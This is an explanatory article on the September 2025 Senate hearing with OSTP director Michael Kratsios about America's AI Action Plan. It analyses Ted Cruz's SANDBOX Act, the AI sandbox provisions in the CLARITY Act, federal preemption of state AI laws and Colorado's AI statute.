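# The September 2025 Senate hearing with Michael Kratsios on America's AI Action Plan

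## The hearing and the plan it examined

On 10 September 2025 a US Senate subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), about America's AI Action Plan, the artificial intelligence strategy that the Trump administration had published seven weeks earlier. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas released a legislative framework for AI and the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. Much of the argument that morning was about how far Congress should free AI companies from federal and state rules. Senators also pressed Kratsios on biased models, cuts to research, and data centres' use of water and electricity.

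The session ran from 10:01 to 11:44 a.m., according to the official printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Kratsios was the only witness, and it was the first hearing of that Congress for the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chairs the subcommittee and presided. Some accounts name Cruz as the subcommittee's chairman, but he took part as chairman of the full Commerce Committee. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin was the subcommittee's ranking member, or senior Democrat, and Maria Cantwell of Washington holds the same position on the full committee. Fifteen senators attended. Five later sent written questions, which the committee printed with Kratsios's answers. The printed record contains errors, including a heading that lists Baldwin as a senator "from Minnesota".

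### Kratsios and his office

Kratsios joined the first Trump administration in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and became chief technology officer in 2019. He left government in 2021 and became managing director of Scale AI, a data company (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). The Senate confirmed him as head of OSTP on 25 March 2025 by 74 votes to 25. The White House announced the result, with tributes from industry, in *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director* (2025).

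His office has more influence than authority. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give the President scientific advice. In *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Blevins (2023) writes that the director advises the President, helps the White House budget office review agencies' research spending, and helps coordinate federal research programmes. The office is small, with an appropriation of $7.96 million in fiscal year 2023. None of these duties lets the director command another agency or move its money. When Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Kratsios to promise that Michigan would not lose federal funds over its AI laws, Kratsios answered that he had "no control over the budgets of individual agencies" and referred him to the cabinet secretaries.

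### What the Action Plan contains

The plan grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025, and its drafters drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a later hearing with Kratsios. Kratsios was one of the plan's three authors. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, names the other two as David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

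The plan published on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page has three "pillars", divided into thirty headings. Each heading has a short rationale and a list of recommended actions, most of them assigned to a lead agency. Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, put the total number of actions at over 90.

Half of the headings belong to the first pillar, on innovation. It covers deregulation, the adoption of AI by business and government, open models that anyone may download, scientific data, and research into how AI systems work and how to test them. It also recommends that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back. The second pillar, on infrastructure, covers permits for data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and the tradespeople to build them. The third calls for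 promoting American AI abroad and tightening controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that rivals can buy.

The plan does not have the force of law. Congress never voted on it, although AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online copy of the text, labels it "enacted". Several of its recommendations begin with verbs such as "explore" or "convene", and Kratsios told Peters that the plan was "a set of recommended policy actions". CSET likewise described its key proposals as only proposals, restricted to tools that the federal government already has. Those tools are still considerable, since agencies can rewrite their own regulations, attach conditions to grants and choose what to buy. Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. By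 January 2026 the National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories, in line with one recommendation.

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan was released. They go further than the plan because they direct agencies to act. One allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a test of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Another speeds up federal permits for data centres and has agencies offer financial support to qualifying projects, including those with an electrical load above 100 megawatts. The third sets up a programme to export American AI. Kratsios told Budd that the Commerce Department had 90 days to ask industry for proposals under the export order.

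### Why the administration wanted Congress

Cruz asked Kratsios whether the United States could win the AI race without legislation. Kratsios replied that the administration could do "only so much" without Congress, and he cited a precedent from Trump's first term. Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, and Congress then included many of the order's activities in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021.

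One reason to want a statute is that it is harder to reverse than an executive order. Budd had just praised Trump for rescinding President Biden's executive order on AI, and a later president could do the same to Trump's. Another reason is that a statute can make changes that agencies cannot. In his prepared testimony, Kratsios (2025) asked for help with regulatory sandboxes, permitting reform and preventing "balkanized rulemaking", by which he meant conflicting state laws. An agency can revise its own rules on these subjects, but it cannot amend the statutes behind them, and a list of recommendations to federal agencies does not override state law. Congress was slow to act on his requests. In June 2026, two lawmakers, a Republican and a Democrat, were still only publishing a discussion draft of a national framework, as they explained in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National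 Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

State law was the most sensitive of these subjects because Cruz had lost a fight over it ten weeks before the hearing. He had championed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of the year's budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 (Axios, *Senate strips AI moratorium*, 2025; Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered the amendment with Cantwell's support after walking away from a compromise with Cruz. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. The Senate's version would have withheld federal money from states that regulate AI, but accounts differed on how much. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that those states would have been kept out of a new $500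 million fund, while Cantwell's office maintained that $42 billion in broadband grants was at stake. Blackburn told MeriTalk (*Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*) that she wanted Congress to pass protections for children and for privacy before it stopped the states from writing their own. The opposition was less solid than the count suggests, since Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the compromise had failed. Trump signed the budget bill without it on 4 July.

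### Cruz's framework

The framework that Cruz released on the morning of the hearing brought the question of state law back as one item in a longer programme. Its five parts, as he listed them to the subcommittee, were to:

- speed up permits for AI infrastructure and give entrepreneurs more freedom, with the SANDBOX Act as the first step;
- protect free speech, in particular against government attempts to censor Americans;
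- prevent a "patchwork" of burdensome AI regulation, including conflicting state laws;
- stop harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and scams aimed at older people;
- defend "human value and dignity", partly by giving bioethics more weight in federal policy.

On free speech, Cruz's prepared remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz*, concerned censorship by "foreign governments". The printed record omits the word "foreign", so the remark also covers the U.S. government. Cruz may simply have misspoken, since his question to Kratsios was about censorship rules in foreign countries. It was Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, who brought up domestic censorship, recalling a lawsuit he had filed over it against the Biden administration.

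Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) described the approach as "light-touch" and noted that it could preempt state rules, overriding them with federal law. It was unclear how it would do so. Only the first of the five parts had a bill attached, as Erwin pointed out the next day in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, an otherwise admiring piece. The rest were broad principles that Cruz hoped to turn into legislation.

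### The race with China

Budd, Cruz and Kratsios all cited China as the reason to move quickly, though their arguments differed somewhat. Budd said that China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 and directs state money to favoured firms, and that America would stay ahead by leaving the work to private companies in a free market. Cruz expected the rules and uses of AI around the world to reflect the values of whichever country led its development, and he warned that a Chinese victory could bring "an order built on surveillance and coercion".

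Kratsios talked mostly about markets. He testified that the United States had held a comfortable lead in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. He did not say how he measured it. He cited Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, as an example of what might go wrong. As chief technology officer, he had travelled the world to talk to ministers about Huawei when, by his account, America lacked a competitive product. He said America now had the best AI chips and models, and he wanted foreign governments to adopt them before China had chips of its own to export. He gave a second example to Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Just after the plan's release, China had used a conference in Shanghai to promote a new international body, based there, that would write global rules for AI.

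The argument about markets is the easiest of the three to test, because it depends on whose products other countries buy. It also fits poorly with Budd's, because the plan doesn't leave exports to the market alone. It enlists the Export-Import Bank, the State Department and other agencies to help close export deals, and Kratsios told Budd that officials would work "hand in glove" with companies to find customers.

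The Democrats did not dispute that the United States was in a race with China. Cantwell said she did not want China to profit from data centres in the Middle East, and Baldwin argued that the administration's cuts to science would damage the country's ability to compete. A senator could therefore accept everything Kratsios said about China and still want more public research or firmer rules. Cruz's case for fewer rules depends on existing regulation having caused the American lead to shrink, but the hearing produced little evidence that it had.

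### Exports, standards and education

The two parties came closest to agreement on exports. The order signed in July refers to the American AI "technology stack", which Kratsios divided into three layers: chips, the models that run on them, and the applications that developers build on top. He hoped that developers abroad would adapt American models and run them on American chips, so that each new application in farming or medicine added to the American system. If they built on Chinese models and chips, the same process would benefit China.

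Cantwell asked whether Kratsios would support what she called a "tech-NATO" of countries with shared standards. He did not adopt the term, but he described a similar idea in which export packages could include components from allied countries' companies, which would make the packages more attractive to buyers there. He also cited agreements to supply American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the first large deals of this kind.

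On technical standards, Cantwell was pleased that the plan included ideas from bills that the committee had approved but that had then stalled. Young said that he and Cantwell would reintroduce one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models, and have it promote voluntary standards. Kratsios said he would be glad to work on the bill. When Cantwell asked him in writing whether he would commit to supporting such a law, Kratsios promised to work with her on legislation about NIST but did not mention writing CAISI into law.

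AI education also drew support from both sides. Kratsios cited a White House task force on the subject, which the First Lady had chaired the week before. In written answers, he reported that by August 2025 the Labor Department had identified over 120 apprenticeship programmes centred on AI, with about 2,000 apprentices. Programmes for the trades that build AI infrastructure had more than 350,000. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, supported the aim but told him that the government could not rebuild the workforce while eliminating the agencies meant to help.

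### Data centres, water and electricity

There was less agreement about data centres. Baldwin said several were planned or under construction in Wisconsin, and asked what Kratsios would say to residents worried about the millions of gallons of water that data centres consume each day. He said the President and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency were committed to clean air and clean water. She then asked how the plan's changes to Clean Water Act rules would affect the Great Lakes and their groundwater. He said any change would go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and the public responds.

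When Baldwin asked about the quantity of water, Kratsios talked about its cleanliness instead. The plan does not address quantity either. Its main proposal on water is for agencies to explore a nationwide permit for data centres under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which governs the filling of wetlands and streams, and to spare developers from giving notice before they build. That would speed up construction but would not affect how much water a finished data centre draws.

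Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Kratsios whether he knew how much data centres would raise household electricity bills. The answer was "I am not familiar with that number, no," which the printed record attributes to Budd, although the question was for Kratsios. Markey then cited an unnamed analysis that put the increase at as much as 25 percent over four years, and said data centres had already added $15 a month to the average home's bill in Ohio. Kratsios gave no forecast of his own, but said that he did not know the study and that no administration had been more committed to generating power and lowering its cost.

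The underlying dispute was about electricity supply. Markey accused the administration of cancelling wind and solar projects as demand was climbing, including an offshore wind farm that was 80 percent complete. A few minutes earlier, Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had argued that wind and solar made up 94 percent of new generating capacity over the previous four years and that AI needed gas, coal and nuclear power instead. Kratsios agreed with Moreno, and the plan broadly does too. It favours "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed, and opposes the early closure of existing plants. But Moreno was talking about reliability, while Markey was talking about prices in the next few years. A shortage of new capacity can raise bills whatever fuel planners prefer, and Kratsios did not explain how the plan would keep household bills down while new plants were being built.

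In his written answers, Kratsios reported that the Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and had begun seeking private companies to build and power the centres at three of them.

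## Regulatory sandboxes and the SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, the only finished bill in Cruz's framework, would create a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time, under agreed conditions, with some rules waived or changed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. The Action Plan recommended that federal agencies set up sandboxes for AI, while Cruz wanted a single programme under OSTP that covered the rules of nearly every agency.

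### The argument for sandboxes

Supporters point out that many existing rules predate modern AI, so a rule may block a useful product for reasons unrelated to safety. A supervised trial, they argue, lets the regulator see how the product works and write a better rule. In the meantime, conditions such as a time limit and a duty to report accidents should keep the risk small. In a statement included in Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*, Cruz called the bill the first step toward a new AI framework that can "cut through bureaucratic red tape".

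Soon after the hearing, OSTP asked the public which federal rules were hindering AI, and Lawfare described some of the responses. Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, wanted the Federal Reserve to confirm that its 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' quantitative models does not apply to generative AI. The guidance predates the technology, so it may well fit badly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they turned down an application, since some AI models are hard to interpret. The rule's age is a weaker argument for that request, because borrowers need an explanation whether a model or a loan officer rejects them.

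Kratsios defended the second step of the argument, about evidence, by citing a pilot programme for commercial drones that the first Trump administration had set up. He told Cruz that data from those trials had made possible a rule on flights beyond the operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration had only proposed that rule, in August 2025, and was still taking public comments on the day of the hearing. Kratsios, however, described it as "just promulgated a few months ago", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record.

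The pilot programme began in 2017, about eight years before the draft rule. The example makes it plausible that trials produce useful data, but it does not suggest that they produce rules quickly. The FAA also ran the drone programme itself, using its existing powers to waive its own rules, so the example supports sandboxes run by the regulator, a different arrangement from the one in Cruz's bill.

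In Britain, too, the regulator runs the sandbox. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a 2020 Bank for International Settlements paper by Cornelli and colleagues, found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it, relative to firms that did not enter. That is good evidence that a sandbox helps young companies find investors, but it does not settle whether customers were as safe as before or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

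### One company's path through the bill

The *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give OSTP a year to set up the programme. Suppose, for example, that a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans, and improves its model every month. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation requires the maker of such a device to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company wants to release its updates without that step.

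The company could ask for relief from any "covered provision", which means an agency's rule and the guidance, bulletins and FAQs that go with it. The term includes rules that Congress specifically ordered an agency to write. It does not include requirements in the statute itself, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*. The company could therefore ask to skip the FDA's rule on updates, but it would still have to meet the requirements in the medical device statute. Similarly, in the lending example, Congress itself gave rejected borrowers the right to a statement of reasons, so a waiver could only loosen the regulators' rules about what the statement must contain.

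In its application, the company would name each rule it wants waived, describe the foreseeable risks of a waiver, and explain why the benefits outweigh them. The benefits can include those to consumers and to the "operational efficiency" of the company's own business. OSTP could help the company fill in the form.

OSTP would have 14 days to send the completed application to the FDA. The FDA would consult industry and technical experts and decide within 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension. To refuse, it would have to explain in writing how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why approving part of the request would not work. If the FDA would accept a safer version, it would recommend changes to the application. The company would then have 60 days to revise it, and the FDA would have up to 60 more days to review the revision.

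If the FDA missed its deadline, the OSTP director would presume that the agency had no objection and could then move ahead with the application. Because refusing takes much more work than staying silent, a short-staffed agency might let through waivers it would have rejected with more time. Supporters can fairly reply that without such a rule, an agency could block an application by ignoring it.

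If the FDA refused the application because an update might make the software miss tumours in some patients, the company could appeal to the OSTP director. He would have 60 days to decide whether the company had "sufficiently" addressed the FDA's concerns. If he decided it had, he would approve the application himself.

The waiver would take effect once the company, the director and the head of the FDA had signed an agreement setting out the waived rules and the steps to limit risk. OSTP would have 45 days to provide the agreement. The bill does not make clear what would happen if the head of the FDA lost the appeal and then declined to sign. Even if every official used all the time allowed, the company would have its agreement in about eight months, not counting the time it spent writing the appeal.

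The waiver would last two years. The company would have to tell patients on a public website that it was taking part in the sandbox, that the software might not work as intended, and that they could still hold it liable for harm. If an incident injured a patient, the company would also have to report it to OSTP and the FDA within 72 hours.

The company could renew four times, for ten years in all. The FDA would have no say in renewals. The director would have to grant each one unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement without fixing the breach. Ten years is a long time for a test, particularly of software that changes every month. The programme would end 12 years after its launch, so a company that joined in the fifth year could not stay for the full ten.

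### The less noticed clauses

The director could propose waiving any covered provision, without an application from a company, if he thought this would advance AI in the United States. Once the agency approved, any company could apply to use the waiver. If the agency refused, the director would respond to its objections in writing and then decide himself whether that response was adequate.

A waiver open to every company is close to a rule change, which agencies normally have to put through notice and comment. Kratsios had promised Baldwin that process for the clean water rules. The bill requires public comment on OSTP's procedure for reviewing applications, but not on individual applications. For those, the agency only has to consult the private sector and technical experts.

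Agencies would have to weigh the benefits of a waiver against risks to health and safety, the "risk of economic damage", and the risk of unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", which would cover a delivery robot denting a car but not a financial program losing someone's savings. In the second case, the agency could still object if it judged the company's conduct unfair or deceptive.

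Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or to ask a court for an order, such as one to stop a harmful practice. How much this protects them depends on the rule. Only the government can enforce the FDA's device rules, so even today a patient whose tumour a device missed could not sue for a breach of them. The patient would have to rely on state law, such as negligence law.

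The programme could also lead to permanent changes to the rules. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules he thought it should repeal or amend, and Congress could do so through a faster procedure than usual. Committees would have ten legislative days to act, and senators could not filibuster the motion to take up the resolution. The bill sets no limit on the Senate debate that follows, so opponents might still be able to block the resolution at that stage. The stated purpose of the list is to identify rules that companies have operated safely without, but the director could also add any rule he believed Congress should repeal "for any reason", even if no company had operated without it.

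### What Kratsios and Cruz told the subcommittee

Cantwell asked Kratsios whether sandboxes were for specific uses of AI, or whether he and the "AI Czar" would be "waving a wand every day saying no and yes". He replied, "No, no, that sits with the agencies."

Cantwell had asked about the centres of excellence in the Action Plan, and Kratsios's answer was consistent with the plan, which leaves sandboxes to the agencies. Even under Cruz's bill, the agency would decide first and its head would be a party to the agreement. But a few minutes earlier Kratsios had told Cruz that he was "very excited" to work on making sandboxes law, and Cruz's bill would let the OSTP director overturn an agency's refusal. The answer to Cantwell would therefore be misleading as a description of the bill.

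Cruz told the subcommittee that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people using AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". This is largely correct if "laws" means statutes. A company with a waiver would still have to obey every statute and every rule that its agreement did not mention, and consumers could still sue it. But agency rules also bind companies, and while the waiver lasted, the government could not prosecute or fine the company for breaking the rules named in it. The government could still fine a competitor without a waiver for breaking those rules.

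The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made a similar defence. It stressed the duty to report incidents and said that a company that fails to comply "immediately" loses its protection. The bill is less clear. The shield against enforcement applies only while the company keeps to its agreement, which supports the institute's reading. However, the director must give a company in breach at least 30 days to correct the problem before revoking the waiver, and he may extend that period. An agency that tried to fine the company during that period could face a dispute over which clause applied.

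### Whether OSTP should run it

Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, thanked Cruz for his effort but said she was "not sure that OSTP is the appropriate place for it, if we need one". She did praise the sandbox that Delaware had launched that summer. Blackburn mentioned a bill for a quantum technology sandbox that she had written with Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat.

Blunt Rochester did not explain her doubt, but she had good reason for it. OSTP is a small advisory office, and the bill would have it handle applications about medicine, aviation, banking and many other fields, rule on appeals, and check that companies kept to their agreements, without providing any money for the work.

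There is still a case for a central office. A single AI product may fall under several agencies, and applying once is simpler than applying to each of them. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for allowing harmful products but seldom notices when they block useful ones. An appeal to someone outside the agency could correct for that. But Kratsios, who would hear the appeals, would have a bias of his own, since he testified that global dominance in AI was "a mandate for my tenure at OSTP". An independent panel with relevant expertise could hear appeals without that conflict.

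James Goodwin, of the Center for Progressive Reform, worried about favouritism. A rule change applies to every company, while a waiver benefits only those that get one, so an administration could use waivers to reward its friends. *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* (Goodwin, 2025) called this use of deregulation "prone to abuse". The bill offers some protection, since OSTP would have to name the recipients in an annual report to Congress, and courts could review the agency's decisions. But the list of decisions open to review does not expressly include the director's ruling on an appeal, where political pressure would be most likely to matter.

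The American Prospect also criticised the programme's scope, noting that the bill does not limit how many rules a company can include in an application or how many applications it can make. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would make public safety "optional", in a statement quoted by the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government. That overstates the bill's effect, because agencies would have to consider safety and companies would have to reduce the risks they identified.

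In September 2026 Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner argued in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the bill used AI as cover for broad deregulation. The bill's definitions give this argument some support. A product qualifies if it contains AI "in whole or in part", so a company could seek relief for an ordinary product with a minor AI feature. The agency could refuse such a request, but the director could overrule the refusal. The director could also choose which rules to recommend for repeal, though permanent repeal would still need an act of Congress. Whether the programme stayed close to its stated purpose would therefore depend heavily on the director.

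Republicans have not agreed that OSTP should run a sandbox programme either. In March 2026 Mike Lee of Utah introduced the PIONEER Act, which Congress.wiki summarises as a general sandbox for products and services. The bill would put the sandbox in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House budget office that reviews agencies' rules. That office has more experience of regulation than OSTP, but the programme would still be under White House control, to which Goodwin objected.

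### The bill's fate and the CLARITY Act

In June 2026, Cruz's bill was still in the Commerce Committee, which he chairs, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it. If it lapses, Cruz would have to reintroduce it in a Senate under Democratic control.

A narrower AI sandbox got further as part of a cryptocurrency bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), which would divide oversight of crypto between two federal regulators. The House passed the bill in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its version in May 2026 by 15 to 9, according to *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*, from Senator Lummis's office. The Senate version included "AI Innovation Labs", through which financial firms could test AI under relaxed rules.

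The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that members of both parties reintroduced a separate bill in July 2025 to create the labs. CongressDocket, a bill tracker, lists seven agencies that would each have a lab, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A firm would propose another way to meet a rule's aim, and its own regulator would decide whether to accept it. This process is closer to the British model and the drone programme than to Cruz's bill.

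According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026), firms could apply to the sandbox in the July 2026 Senate text starting one year after the bill became law. They would have to show that their project promoted innovation while keeping safeguards for consumers and financial stability and against money laundering.

These conditions did not satisfy the bill's opponents. Seventy-eight civil rights, labour and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders on 31 July asking them to remove the labs (Americans for Financial Reform, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill*, 2026). A similar coalition had objected to financial AI sandboxes in May (Americans for Financial Reform, *AFR Joined by 89 Groups to Oppose Financial AI Sandbox Giveaway*, 2026). JURIST was among the outlets that covered the July letter in August (*Coalition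 pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act*, 2026).

The groups accepted that AI could cut costs and detect fraud. But they argued mainly that banks already use it for customer service, lending and trading without breaking existing law, so they do not need exemptions. They warned that lending models could discriminate, that automated fraud checks could freeze people's accounts by mistake, and that banks could use AI to understate their own risks.

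The point about existing use is strong because it challenges the claim that current rules are an obstacle. Particular rules could still block particular products, and a firm would have to show this in its application. The letter also warned that people harmed by a test would have "little to no path for redress". That seems overstated, since Davis Wright Tremaine found that the July text preserved existing private rights to sue.

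The labs were a small part of a bill of more than 600 pages, and its progress depended on the dispute over crypto. EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026) reported that a motion to advance the bill failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, with 49 votes in favor and 50 against. It needed 60 votes to pass. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributed the result to Democrats' opposition and noted that critics found the crypto rules too lenient. The vote was procedural, so it did not kill the bill. In mid-November, Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) still treated its passage before January as an open question.

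## Federal preemption and the states' own AI laws

The SANDBOX Act would not change state law, so a company with a federal waiver would still have to follow state AI rules. The federal government has three ways to change that. Congress can pass a statute that preempts state law, usually by replacing it with a federal rule. It can impose a moratorium, which stops states from enforcing their rules for a set period, with or without a federal replacement. Or the government can put conditions on federal grants, so that a state can keep its law but loses the grant if it does.

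Only Congress can enact the first two. The President can use the third without new legislation, but only where the statute authorizing a grant lets an agency choose the terms. The Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that conditions on federal grants must be clear and related to the grant's purpose. The President can also have federal lawyers argue in court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already overrides a state's rule, but a judge decides whether it does.

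### Kratsios's case for preemption

Cruz asked Kratsios why AI laws such as California's and Colorado's were a threat, and whether the administration supported preempting them. Kratsios replied that a patchwork of state rules was "anti-innovation" because it made it extremely difficult to offer a product across the country. He said it also favoured large technology companies because they "have armies of lawyers" to deal with each state's requirements. He wanted to work with Congress on preemption.

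The first part of the argument is strongest for general-purpose models, which a company sells in the same form everywhere. If one state's rule is stricter than the rest, the company may find it cheapest to follow that rule nationwide, and that state's legislature then makes policy for people who did not elect it. The second part rests on fixed costs, because reading and complying with a law takes roughly the same legal work for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand.

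Kratsios did not quantify these costs or name a product that a state law had kept off the market. The closest thing to evidence in the Senate Commerce Committee's record came from Premier, a company that buys supplies for hospitals. Premier wrote that differing state privacy laws put startups at a disadvantage and added "prohibitive cost to growth", but it gave no figures either. It also wrote that a federal privacy law "need not interfere with state-level requirements related to automated decision-making", the subject of Colorado's AI law.

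Some state laws try to limit the burden on small companies. Colorado's 2024 act spared many businesses with fewer than fifty employees from its most demanding paperwork if they used an AI product as its maker intended and did not train it on their own data. A business could also reuse an assessment it had prepared under a similar law. But small companies that built these products had no comparable exemption, so Kratsios's point applies more to startups that develop AI than to those that buy it.

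Technology industry leaders pressed for preemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Their support suggests that preemption would benefit more than just small firms. It does not refute Kratsios's claim that the patchwork of state laws helps large companies against their rivals, because a large company may dislike a cost even when it hurts competitors more.

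### Blackburn's defence of the states

The best-known reply to Kratsios is that states act because Congress has not. Blackburn, a Republican who had led the fight against the moratorium, made this argument at the hearing when speaking about musicians, authors and other creators whose work AI companies use to train their models. She said states had played an important role "because Congress has proven incapable of passing legislation" to protect content, and that Congress had been trying to pass an online privacy law for 13 years.

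Federal law already prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, so copyright is not the best example of her point. States have more freedom to protect a person's voice and likeness, as Tennessee did in 2024. Kratsios replied in writing that developers should be able to train models on the facts and information in books and articles without complex negotiations over copyright. He did not respond to her point about the states.

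### What Colorado's law required

Cruz told the subcommittee that Colorado made big tech companies inform the state's attorney general about anyone whose use of AI might cause a "so-called disparate impact". A disparate impact occurs when a practice that formally treats everyone alike still puts one group at a disadvantage. Kratsios did not question Cruz's description and called the law "a very good example" of why preemption was necessary.

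The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) requires companies to report discrimination by their own AI systems, but not to report users. It covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. Suppose a software company sells a program for ranking job applicants, and an employer in Denver uses it. If the software company's tests showed that the program had probably caused unlawful discrimination against older applicants, the company would have 90 days to tell the attorney general and every employer it knew to be using the program. If the employer discovered the discrimination itself, it would have 90 days to tell the attorney general. Neither would have to report the recruiter who ran the program or an ordinary person using a chatbot.

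Cruz was right that the act reached disparate impact, because it defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", though the word "unlawful" appears to limit the act to discrimination that other laws already prohibit. A software company's report might also lead the attorney general to one of its business customers, which is a "user" in a loose sense. Cruz also complained that states were "criminalizing neutral algorithms", but Colorado's act created no crime. A violation was an unfair trade practice, and only the attorney general could bring a case.

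The reporting duty never took effect. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn it. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the state senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6.

The duties in Colorado's new law begin on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), businesses will have to tell people when they use automated decision-making technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and the person may correct wrong data and request human review. The summary mentions no duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.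 The rewrite also dropped the 2024 act's broad references to "algorithmic discrimination", according to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*.

Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Colorado's attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October on detailed rules, and that enforcement remained suspended after xAI's lawsuit. Colorado's retreat from its 2024 act gives some support to those who thought the act too burdensome, but it also weakens the case for federal intervention, because the state's own legislature removed the clause Cruz objected to.

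### Peters's questions about money

The Action Plan could not preempt Colorado's law or any other, so it relied on the third tool, federal money. Peters asked Kratsios who would decide which state laws were "prudent" and which were "unduly restrictive". Kratsios said the agencies that fund each programme would. Peters asked who in the agencies, and Kratsios deferred to their secretaries. Peters suggested it could be the President, depending on "how he feels when he wakes up in the morning". Kratsios answered that the secretaries were well placed to carry out the plan. Peters said he could not find anyone named in the plan.

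Peters then gave Michigan as an example. The state had just passed laws, with large majorities from both parties, that made it a crime to use AI for sexual exploitation. It already had laws against deepfakes, or realistic AI fakes, in political campaigns. Peters asked Kratsios to commit that Michigan would not lose money over these laws. Kratsios would not, and again referred him to the secretaries. Peters took this to mean that Kratsios might object to protecting people from sexual exploitation. That was unfair, since Kratsios had declined to make a promise about other agencies' money and had not criticised the laws. Later in the hearing, Kratsios praised the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes.

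Peters's wording also made the funding condition sound broader than it was. He quoted the plan as opposing AI funding for states "with burdensome AI regulations". The plan's phrase is "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", and it recommends that agencies limit funding if a state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". A law against sexual deepfakes would probably not make a research grant, for example, less effective. Still, Peters had found a real gap, because the plan did not define "burdensome" or give states a way to challenge an agency's judgement.

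### Hickenlooper's general law and Kratsios's alternative

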